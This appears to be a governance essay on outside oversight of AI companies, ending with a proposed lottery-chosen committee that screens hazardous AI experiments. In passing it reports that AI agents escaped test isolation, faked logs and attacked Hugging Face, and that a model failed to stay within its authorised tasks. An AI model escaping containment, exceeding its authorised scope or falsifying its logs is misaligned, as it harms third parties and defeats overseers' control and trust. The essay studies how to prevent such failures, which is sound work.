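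Google dissolved the council on 4 April. In a note added to the original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), the company said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". The members had no standing except Google's invitation, which Google withdrew after nine days. The employees had no formal say either, but they had more influence over the council than it had over Google. The council never gave any advice, so its case can't show whether advice works.

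DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, made a more serious attempt. In February 2016 it invited nine prominent people, including the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, to scrutinise its new health division, which worked with British hospitals. One of the nine recalls in the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that DeepMind expected criticism because people worried about Google getting even more data. The reviewers could give advice and draw public attention to failings. DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017) says they could ask any question and explore any area, and Suleyman and King's *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (2017) says the reviewers had "full access".

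The reviewers seem to have influenced how the division worked. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) acknowledged that their first report had raised important questions about public engagement, data governance and people's behaviour. Their second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) came with separate reviews of patient engagement and of how people used the division's software. But the reviewers had not helped decide whether to start the work, since DeepMind's first hospital project dates from July 2015, seven months before the panel existed (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

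In late 2018 DeepMind transferred the division to Google, and the panel ended. The official reason was that the panel had been designed for a British organisation, which would now become part of a global one, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the reviewers and DeepMind had disagreed about access to information, whether the advice was binding, and how independent DeepMind still was from Google. The dispute over access is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's promise of full access, though the company may have meant access only to its health work. The reviewers could not prevent the transfer, even though it left them with no work to review.

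### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, the American maker of the Taser stun gun, created an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised Axon not to put facial recognition in its police body cameras, and Axon agreed. Members later cited this kind of influence in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

The board then spent more than a year considering a proposal to let police test drones armed with Tasers. Unlike many outside advisers, it saw the plan early. In spring 2022, most members advised against the trial. A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop attacks in schools and other places. The board had never considered that use, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

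MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement. Smith defended the plan as a contribution to public debate. Nine members resigned on 6 June, out of 13 according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). They complained that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). Axon paused the project.

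The board members' resignations achieved what their advice had not, though criticism of the announcement from outside the board may also have contributed.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board binding power only over whether particular posts should stay online. The board began hearing cases in 2020, and Meta must follow its decisions unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but does not have to follow them.

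The company chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it pick the other founding members. It put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board and could not take the money back, so the members depended less on its goodwill than Google's or Axon's advisers did.

A 2023 case from Cambodia showed the difference between the board's two powers. Hun Sen, then the prime minister, had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

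The board also depends on Meta for information. While reviewing Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven. Some of those were about how Facebook's design had affected the spread of Trump's posts, which arguably mattered more than any one post.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Meta's Oversight Board could not prevent either change, and in April it criticised the company for announcing them hastily. An AI committee with similar powers could overrule a chatbot's answer to one question but could not control how the company trained its next model.

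### Public input to AI models

AI companies have also asked ordinary people how their models should behave. In May 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public set rules for AI systems. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One of the winners, the Meaning Alignment Institute, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion. It then asked them which of the values behind people's answers were wiser.

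OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being, but it set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025 that team published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who had compared possible answers to questions on which values differ. OpenAI checked their preferences against its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, and found that the preferences mostly matched it. Where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes to the wording and rejected or postponed others.

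Anthropic went further by training a model on principles proposed by members of the public. Its method, constitutional AI, trains a model to criticise and improve its own answers using a written list of principles. For Collective Constitutional AI, published in October 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles and vote on one another's suggestions. They used Polis, an online tool designed to find points on which different groups agree. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

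The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, rewrote the popular ones as principles, and trained a small model on them. About half of the ideas in the public's list overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. A model trained on Anthropic's list did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and had similar political leanings, but the model trained on the public's list showed less bias in each of nine social categories, including disability.

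This is good evidence that public input can change how a model behaves without making it less capable. But the model was an experiment, and the project had much less effect on Anthropic's product. In 2024 the company added one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, to the list it used for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

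The companies chose the questions, and in these projects they never asked participants whether a company should train a more capable model or run a dangerous test. The biologists on Nantucket had also chosen the questions, but the islanders could refuse to have the mice.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Some companies have given formal power to higher-level bodies. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first they could choose one of five directors, and later a majority, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that their appointees became a majority when Vas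 Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The trustees also advise Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with it.

Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive or any other employee, as a company spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the company's 2026 prospectus. The trustees could replace directors until the board was willing to act, which would put strong pressure on the company in a long dispute but would be too slow to stop a test due to begin the next day.

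Critics doubt that even this power is secure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's defenders call this a failsafe against trustees who misuse their position. Some failsafe is reasonable because nobody elected the trustees, but stockholders would be most tempted to use it when the trustees had made an expensive decision for safety.

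Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), but its new investors have little say over such matters. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder questions through a single special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This may protect the company from investors who want it to take more risks, but it leaves a lot of power with the people the trust is supposed to check.

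The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

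There is no public evidence that the trust has stopped or delayed a model or an experiment. Anthropic has warned investors that its public mission could lead it to delay or give up business opportunities, but has not described a case where the trustees made it do so. Directors chosen by the trust may have been more cautious than others would have been, but outsiders could not easily detect this.

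### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed model releases. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board, and its first members included Sam Altman, whose decisions it would examine (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the committee within months. OpenAI then made it independent of management and gave it the authority to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

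In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee a condition of letting OpenAI restructure its business. Kolter would sit on the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent but not on the company's board, although he could attend the company's board meetings. Soon afterwards he declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

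Kolter answered the question in court the following May, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups critical of the restructuring, quotes the transcript. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted. He had an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was testifying in court, and the groups that published his testimony would have had more reason to call the committee useless. He did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why.

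The committee's role in the decisions of the following months is unknown. In August, OpenAI slowed its work on a model called Astra because its own safety framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September over concerns its researchers had raised. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. None of these accounts mentions the committee. It may have been involved in private, but staff can also stop a release without it.

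People outside OpenAI also don't know whether the committee heard about the escaping agents before they attacked Hugging Face. The committee might have had the authority to intervene. Its agreement with the company gives it a right to approve actions "relating to safety and security", which could cover a dangerous test as well as a release. But OpenAI has not published the wording or explained how it interprets the phrase.

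Not For Private Gain also found no sign that the committee had its own staff. Its members are part-time directors, and all except Kolter also sit on the company's board. Management briefs them on the safety tests for major releases, so in early July 2026 they probably knew no more than management did.

### Does advice matter without a veto?

The table sets the bodies' strongest powers beside the clearest effects that are publicly known.

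| Body | Who chose the members | Strongest power | Clearest known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Google | Advise | None |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | Advise and criticise in public | Closer attention to patients and users |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Advise | No facial recognition in body cameras |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first, Meta and the co-chairs it had picked | Decide individual cases | Removal or return of particular posts |
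| Public input projects | Researchers, by recruiting participants | Advise | A new principle for Claude and edits to OpenAI's Model Spec |
| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Elect most directors | A board majority, but no known delay |
| OpenAI's committee | OpenAI's board | Delay or stop a release | Two formal requests for delay |

Most of these bodies affected wording, individual cases or the timing of a release. None is known to have stopped an experiment or changed which research a company pursued. They also depended on the companies for information and usually for their existence. OpenAI's committee is a partial exception, because the company cannot quietly abolish it without breaking its agreements with two states. Cambridge's board had similar support from its city.

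Axon's decision on facial recognition is the best evidence against this pattern. Although its board had no veto, it persuaded the company to give up a feature that some police forces would probably have bought, which was a decision about what to build rather than about wording. But Axon said at the time that it would continue its research into the technology.

Companies argue that advisers can be useful without a veto. King wrote that the reviewers' "robust challenges" made DeepMind Health better, and he may well have been right. An adviser can notice something the staff have missed, or support an employee who already has doubts. Managers may also speak more freely to people who cannot block their plans. Because good advice often stays private, the public record probably underestimates its effect. But companies choose which successes to publicise, and have little reason to disclose advice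 they ignored.

Advice works best when a company wants its advisers' approval. DeepMind needed the public's trust when it first asked hospitals for patients' data, and Axon listened to its board about facial recognition. When a company wants something else more, as Axon did in 2022, advisers can threaten to embarrass it by resigning, but they can carry out that threat only once. By September 2023 Axon had bought a maker of military drones, and most of the people who had opposed its earlier drone were no longer on the board to question its plans.

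## How could a steering committee for AI research work?

Companies usually chose their advisory panels' members and questions, and sometimes decided when the panels ended. A steering committee that outsiders could rely on would have to make those decisions without the company. Nobody has yet built one for hazardous AI research, so designers have to borrow from citizens' assemblies, biosecurity reviews and proposals for auditing AI.

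It helps to divide up the work first. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs: deciding how much risk society will accept, working out what went wrong in a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. A citizens' assembly, made up of people drawn by lottery who hear evidence and discuss it for several days, could set the acceptable risk and judge the institutions well, because both jobs depend on values and can wait. It would be less suited to diagnosing an incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge. In an emergency, officials would act within limits the assembly had set beforehand.

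Deciding whether a particular experiment may go ahead is too technical for a large assembly and involves too many value judgements to leave to engineers. In one workable arrangement, an assembly of 100 people would write the rules every two years, and a committee of 12 would apply them to individual experiments. A permanent staff would sort the requests, and a duty officer could halt an experiment at any hour.

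### Who is the community?

Even when an experiment puts almost everyone at risk, a lottery needs a list of people to draw from, and each possible list has drawbacks.

The most obvious pool to draw members from is the whole world's population. A proposal in Fortune (2023) described a global assembly on AI running alongside local ones. Its precedent was a European Union conference in 2021–22 that included four panels of 200 randomly chosen citizens. If 50 seats were divided among countries by population, China and India would together fill 17 or 18 and the United States about two. That would reflect who bears the risk, but the United States, home to most frontier developers, might not accept it. Some members would also come from countries where contradicting the government is dangerous.

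In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a faster way to consult the world. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, which could produce a draft statement within months. People from many countries would then improve the draft through online discussions, and national assemblies, followed by a global one, could later amend or replace it.

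Landemore admits that chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity and that the models summarising their answers would not be neutral. She cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Her plan would also make the companies responsible for recording what the public wants from them. That may be acceptable for a broad statement of purpose, which others can correct later, but it would be a poor way to decide whether one of those companies may run a dangerous test.

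A committee chosen by national lottery is easier to connect to a law that developers must obey, but it gives foreigners no say. Another option is to give seats to the people most exposed to intrusions, such as those who run hospital networks or host other companies' software. They know how much harm an intrusion does, but some of them also buy from AI companies or compete with them.

A reasonable compromise is to draw the assembly from the country that regulates the developer and reserve two of the committee's specialist seats for people who run exposed systems, including at least one person from abroad. A single foreign member would not represent the rest of the world, so until governments agree on a joint body, people in other countries would mostly have to rely on the published decisions and their own diplomats.

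### Lottery, appointment or election

The main argument for electing a committee is that voters can remove its members. But few people would vote in an election about AI experiments, and a developer with billions at stake could pay for the campaigns. Appointment finds competent people quickly, and its fairness depends on who makes the appointments. Members chosen by lottery don't have to campaign or please anyone, though the public can't vote them out.

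The fewer people a simple lottery draws, the more likely it is to leave out a given group entirely. If the group makes up a share *p* of the population and the lottery draws *n* people, the chance that nobody from the group is chosen is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 10% of the population and a panel of 12, that is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

| Group's share of the population | Missing from 12 seats | Missing from 50 seats | Missing from 100 seats |
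|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 54% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 28% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

A group can also end up with only one member on the panel, who may find it hard to disagree with everyone else. A group that makes up 10% of the population has a 66% chance of getting one seat or none on a panel of 12, and about a 3% chance on a panel of 50.

These figures assume that everyone drawn agrees to serve, but most people decline, and those who accept are not representative of the population. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives the example of a 100-seat assembly on climate change. If 18% of the population but only 5% of the volunteers were not very concerned about climate change, a simple lottery among the volunteers would seat about five such people instead of 18. The paper also warns that choosing people with technological knowledge for a panel on AI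 would favour the young and well educated.

Organisers deal with this by using a stratified lottery. They invite thousands of people at random and ask those who volunteer about characteristics such as age, sex, education and political views. They set a quota for each characteristic, for example between 16 and 20 seats for people who are not very concerned about climate change. A computer searches for combinations of volunteers that meet all the quotas, and one of these is selected at random. If the quotas guarantee at least one of the 12 seats to the group that makes up 10% of the population, that group's risk of being left out falls from 28% to zero.

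The quotas give someone from a group that rarely volunteers a much better chance of a seat than someone from a group that often does. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* that the older software they tested also shut some people out almost completely. In one real assembly, 825 people volunteered for 75 seats, so equal odds would have been 9.1%. The older software gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. Their replacement met the same quotas and gave everyone at least 2.4%.

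Quotas correct only for characteristics the organisers ask about. The blog post *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021) expresses doubt that quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool of volunteers, with some reason. A retired nurse who gives up four days to discuss AI may differ from one who threw the invitation away, even if both would answer every question on the form the same way. A panel of 12 also can't satisfy many quotas at once.

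The lottery is best suited to the assembly of 100, because a simple lottery for seven seats would have an almost 50% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 10% of the population. Seven of the committee's 12 members could then be drawn from people who had served in the assembly and knew why it wrote the rules. Those seven would not be a representative sample of the public, so the committee's authority would have to come from the assembly's rules.

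### Lay members, specialists and staff

The remaining five members would be specialists. Cambridge's board had no experts in the research and called them as witnesses, whereas biosafety committees consist mostly of scientists. Lay people are most needed for questions that have no technical answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the definition of acceptable risk as an unsolved problem and lists affected members of the public among those who should work on it. The seven lay members could outvote the five specialists on that question, and the specialists could still keep the others from misreading a test log.

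A scientific academy could appoint the specialists, and none of them should work for a frontier developer or own shares in one. Banning all former employees would be too strict, because few other people have seen a frontier training run.

Lay members need time to learn. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests three months of briefings for a different body, a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. They would serve for two years and choose model constitutions, which companies would have to adopt to win certain federal contracts. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials. Using the same writers would be risky for a steering committee, since its members would first learn about AI from the companies they were about to judge. Critics of the industry should write some of the briefings.

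Few people can leave a job for three months without pay. The committee would have to replace members' earnings, cover childcare and guarantee that they could return to work. This is expensive, but Cambridge's standing committee ran short of members within a few years, and an unpaid committee would be mostly retired or rich people. Limiting members to a single two-year term, with no reappointment, would give them less reason to please anybody.

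The committee should hire its own director and technical staff. It should also have money for outside advisers whom the director doesn't choose, so that a member who doubts a staff summary can pay someone else to read the original.

### Funding, secrecy, publication and appeal

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that outsiders can examine a developer properly only if it gives up some control over who the examiners are and what they earn, what they may ask, what they can see, and what happens to their findings. A developer that keeps full control over even one of these can ruin the examination. For example, a company that controls access can in effect veto any question by withholding the evidence.

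The committee could be funded by a levy on every large developer, in proportion to the developer's computing power and fixed for five years. A developer could not reduce its bill by getting a friendlier decision. A fee for each review would be simple, but the committee would earn more by calling more experiments hazardous. Taxes would avoid that problem but would be a less steady source of money, because a hostile legislature could cut the committee's next budget.

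Secrecy is harder to arrange for people chosen by lottery. Security vetting would exclude some of them, perhaps because of debts or relatives abroad, and make the group less representative. Members could instead see all the safety evidence but not the algorithmic secrets, while vetted staff checked that nothing in the withheld material changed the conclusion. Lay members would then have to trust the staff about that material. All members would be legally required to keep secrets, except when reporting danger or misconduct to a regulator. The assembly could meet in public because it would discuss kinds of experiments rather than any company's plans.

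The committee should publish each decision within a week, with the votes, the conditions and the reasons on both sides. It could withhold details that would help an attacker or a competitor, but it should give the reason for each omission and release a fuller record a year or two later. It should also publish how many requests its staff cleared without a full review. Otherwise the committee could look strict in its few public cases while its staff quietly approved nearly all the dangerous research.

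A company whose experiment is refused has a reason to appeal, but the people who would bear the risk of an approved experiment may not know that it exists. Any four members of the committee should therefore be able to appeal against an approval. A second panel that had not heard the case could decide either kind of appeal within ten days, and the disputed part of the experiment would wait until then.

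### Sorting the requests

A large developer may run thousands of experiments a year, and no committee can review them all. Funders of biological research have a similar problem. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), begins with a quick screen of proposals already shortlisted for their scientific value. The funder asks whether the research involves a pathogen known to be capable of causing an epidemic, would make a biological agent more harmful, or uses an agent whose danger is unknown. If the answer to any of these is yes, the proposal gets a detailed assessment. Otherwise, the usual safety checks are enough.

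The screen asks what the agent could do before anyone considers how good the laboratory is. That order is worth copying. OpenAI believed that its test computers were isolated in July 2026, so if a form had asked whether its agents could reach the internet, staff would probably have answered "no". Screening questions for AI should assume that the containment fails:

- If the system got out of its test environment, could it damage computers that belong to other people?
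- Is the experiment likely to improve the system's ability to hack, help someone make a biological weapon, evade monitoring or do AI research?
- Will anyone switch off safeguards that the finished product would have?
- Is the system so new or so large that its abilities are hard to predict?

The last question serves the same purpose as NTI's category for agents of unknown danger. NTI has not finished its guidance for biological research done entirely on computers, so these questions are an untested adaptation.

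The answers would decide how much attention an experiment gets. The time limits in the table are illustrative.

| Route | Which experiments | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | "No" to every question | The developer, subject to random checks | None |
| Fast review | At least one "yes", but little change from an experiment that passed full review | Two staff members and one committee member | 3 working days |
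| Full review | At least one "yes" and no close precedent | The committee | 21 days |
| Emergency halt | A running experiment that sets off an alarm | The duty officer, then the committee | At once, with a review within 3 days |

Anderljung and colleagues point out that aviation regulators similarly give a change to an existing aircraft less scrutiny than a new design. They suggest predicting a new model's abilities from earlier models, then adjusting the scrutiny as its real abilities become clear. A developer might try to avoid full review by making a long series of small changes, so staff should compare each experiment with the last one that passed full review, not with the last small change.

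Suppose a developer ran 10,000 experiments a year and answered "yes" to at least one question for 200 of them. If fast review dealt with 180, the committee would have to review the other 20, which would take 60 days a year at three days each. Five such developers would create 300 days of work, so a shared scheme would require several committees that followed the same rules.

Developers would have a reason to answer "no" too often. Jordan explains that in research on people, the ethics board may decide that a study is harmless enough to skip full review. An AI committee can't check every form, but random checks would be effective. If the developer had wrongly answered "no" for 1% of the remaining 9,800 experiments, staff who examined 200 of them at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one wrong answer.

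The screen would still miss dangers that nobody has thought of. NTI wants researchers to have a plan to pause work and tell the funder if they find something unexpected and dangerous. AI developers would need the same duty, even for experiments that had passed the screen without a single "yes".

### An invented case

Larkfield, a fictional developer, wants to train a model on network-security tasks for six weeks. Up to 2,000 copies of the model would practise breaking into servers that Larkfield owns. The company wants to give the copies internet access so they can read the latest reports of software flaws and download tools. It plans to sell the finished model to hospitals and power companies that want to find weaknesses in their own networks.

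The answers to the first two screening questions are "yes", and Larkfield has never done anything similar, so the request goes to full review. The committee receives the training plan, a map of every system the model could reach, test results from a smaller model, the company's record of past incidents, and the names of the people who can stop the run. The committee's staff add a short summary, and an outside team writes a second one. The outside team gets a bonus for each flaw it finds in the plan.

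In the second week, members question the manager of the training run and the engineer who would be on call at night. They speak in private to an employee who has objected to the plan. They also hear from an embedded evaluator, the security chief of a company that hosts software, and a hospital manager who wants the product. The hospital manager's evidence matters because refusal would also do harm if criminals broke into hospitals that the model could have helped protect.

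NTI requires researchers whose work could cause widespread harm to show that no safer research could achieve the same public health benefit. The committee applies a similar test and asks why the model can't learn from an offline copy of the websites. Larkfield replies that a copy would soon be out of date and the model would do about 10% worse on the newest flaws. The evaluator answers that the newest flaws would be most useful to an escaped agent, because few people have fixed them.

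The members vote on day 21. All 12 approve a first stage of three weeks with an offline copy that staff inspect and update each day. Larkfield has also asked for a second stage in which the model could reach 40 named websites through a filter. Seven members vote for this (five lay members and two specialists), and five vote against (two lay members and three specialists). The assembly's rules require eight votes for any experiment that combines hacking with access to outside systems, so the second stage cannot begin.

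The committee attaches these conditions to the first stage:

- Before the run starts, an outside team spends three days trying to break out of the training environment, and Larkfield repairs whatever it finds.
- The model can report that a task is impossible without losing its reward.
- The logs go to a computer that the model cannot reach, and the embedded evaluator can read them during the run.
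- Any attempt to contact an outside address stops the run until the duty officer agrees to a restart.
- If the model performs much better than predicted, Larkfield pauses and tells the committee.
- Larkfield telephones any outside organisation that the model affects within four hours.

Larkfield can appeal the refusal, or finish the first stage and apply again with the results. If one more member had voted for internet access, any four of the opponents could have appealed, and the second stage would have waited ten days.

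The committee also needs a rule for missed deadlines. Approval by default would let members allow a dangerous experiment by failing to agree, while refusal by default would let a slow committee block useful work without giving a reason. The assembly could choose a different default for each kind of experiment. In this case, the offline stage could have started after 21 days without a vote, but internet access would have had to wait for one.

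Some of these conditions rely on hindsight. Investigators learned about the impossible tasks and the faked logs only after the attack on Hugging Face, and a committee that met in June 2026 might not have anticipated either. It would more likely have asked for a test of the isolation, an ordinary precaution in computer security.

### What citizens' assemblies have achieved

DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, reports that there have been more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events around the world. Some governments have made them permanent. Flanigan and colleagues report that two regional parliaments in Belgium have had standing bodies chosen by lottery since 2019, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) also lists permanent bodies in the cities of Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen.

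Two universities, EPFL and the University of Geneva, organised an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the results. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery chose 40 of those 177.

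The weighting worked better for some characteristics than for others. University graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire and 49% of those available, but about 38% of the assembly. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered and 7% of those available. The lottery raised their share to 8% of the assembly, or three people.

Members spent the first weekend hearing from experts and choosing issues, and the second writing proposals. They agreed on 20, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practice, and help for people who lose their jobs. Although 63% of people had said in the questionnaire that they were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or impossible to control, none of the proposals dealt with dangerous experiments. That may be because the organisers asked a broad question. A steering committee's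 assembly would need a much narrower one.

It is too early to say whether anyone will follow the Swiss advice. The organisers published it in February 2026 as material for further discussion, and no authority had promised to act on it. Other assemblies have had more influence. Flanigan and colleagues say that two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. The Irish parliament had commissioned both, and voters made the final decisions in referendums.

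France's assembly on climate change had 150 members, who met for seven long weekends and made 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, claims that more than 60% of the proposals are now policy. That figure is uncertain because it depends on whether proposals the government weakened still count.

Companies have tried the method too. Landemore describes how in 2022 Meta and Stanford researchers brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online discussions about bullying in virtual reality. Meta later held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people. These events show that people in many countries can discuss a technical subject at the same time, but Landemore regards them as one-off pilots.

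More assemblies on AI may follow. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June 2026, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent one in Britain. Both would advise governments on AI and society in general. None of the assemblies described here had to approve or refuse a dangerous experiment, so their record gives much more support to the part of the design that writes rules than to the part that judges individual cases.

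### Speed and competence

DemocracyNext accepts that citizens' assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to hold on a large scale. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* answers that a panel can reconvene very quickly. That is plausible for members who already know the subject, though the French assembly the essay praises needed seven weekends. A better reply is that the assembly can do the slow work in advance, writing rules for hacking tests months before anyone proposes one. The committee would have three weeks for a new kind of experiment, and the duty officer could act in minutes.

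A three-week delay would still hurt a company in a close race, but it is short compared with some earlier advice. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of a frontier model, and cited the rushed certification of the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Developers now release models so often that six months for each would slow them severely. A committee that reviewed only a few dangerous experiments would delay much less work, though it would also miss some problems that six months of testing might find.

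The committee's lay members would have three months of training, two years of practice and five specialists beside them, so they should be more competent than the lay participants in Switzerland, who produced only general proposals in four days. They could rely on the specialists to find the flaw in a network diagram, but would have to notice that nobody had tested the isolation, or that the company's confidence rested on one person's opinion. Cambridge's board managed something similar.

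When the specialists disagree, lay members may believe whoever speaks most confidently. To reduce this risk, each specialist could write down before the discussion how dangerous they think the research is and what evidence would change their estimate. The members would at least learn whether the specialists disagreed about the facts or about how much risk was worth taking. If they disagreed about the facts, the best decision might be to run a smaller experiment that could settle the question.

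### Capture and manipulation

The staff would decide which requests reached the committee and write the summaries that members read first. A director who wanted to avoid conflict, or to get a job at an AI developer later, could therefore influence the committee's decisions without voting.

The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is to detect such influence. A professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introduction to AI, which covered Swiss projects, and spoke again the next day. The members later proposed long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. By the end they also viewed AI more favourably on average. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may have been right, because people who learn about a subject can reasonably conclude that research on it deserves money. But their rating can't settle the matter, since people tend not to notice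 when they have been skilfully influenced.

The best protection against capture is to give the staff competition. Lay members could pick some of the cleared requests at random and ask an outside adviser to review them. The outside team in the Larkfield case had a financial reason to find what the staff's summary left out. These measures would make capture harder to hide, but they would not help much if everyone qualified to review requests hoped to work for the same few companies.

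Outsiders could also try to influence who becomes a member. In 2017 and 2018, a recruiter for the Irish Citizens' Assembly found seven members through personal connections instead of following the procedure. Flanigan and colleagues report that activists who disliked the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased. A public draw would make this kind of cheating harder. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) tested a method that gives every panel on a prepared list an equal chance of being drawn, so that spectators can watch the final draw and understand it.

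Once the members are known, companies and governments may try to persuade, bribe or threaten them. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research finding that elites cannot easily manipulate citizens' assemblies by how they frame an issue. Most assemblies only give advice, though, whereas a vote on a major training run could be worth billions of dollars to a developer.

A developer that wanted approval under the eight-vote rule would need to influence up to eight members. A competitor or a foreign government that wanted to block the same experiment would need to influence only five, and four could delay it for up to ten days by appealing. Requiring more votes for approval therefore protects the public from reckless experiments but also makes sabotage easier. The committee could keep secret the names of the members hearing a case until they had decided it, and record every contact with them. The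 law could also treat interference with a member as seriously as interference with a juror.

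## What could make a company obey a committee?

A company could ignore a committee's decision even if the committee had resisted every attempt to influence it. In the invented case, the committee refused to let Larkfield's hacking model reach 40 websites. If Larkfield obeys and a competitor trains a similar model with full internet access, hospitals may buy the competitor's product because it was trained on the newest flaws. Larkfield would have lost sales by being cautious, and the dangerous training would have happened anyway. Companies are therefore least likely to obey a voluntary committee in a close race, when they are most tempted to take risks.

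### Why one company won't stop alone

Suppose companies A and B each plan a dangerous experiment, and a committee asks both to stop. They compete for a market worth 6 units of profit. If both stop or both continue, each gets 3. If only one continues, it takes the whole market. Each experiment also costs the two companies 1 unit apiece on average, because an accident at either would expose both to lawsuits and restrictions. The table gives A's result first.

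| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | −1, 5 |
| A continues | 5, −1 | 1, 1 |

Each company earns 2 more by continuing, whatever the other does. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the harm to strangers, which doesn't affect either company's profit.

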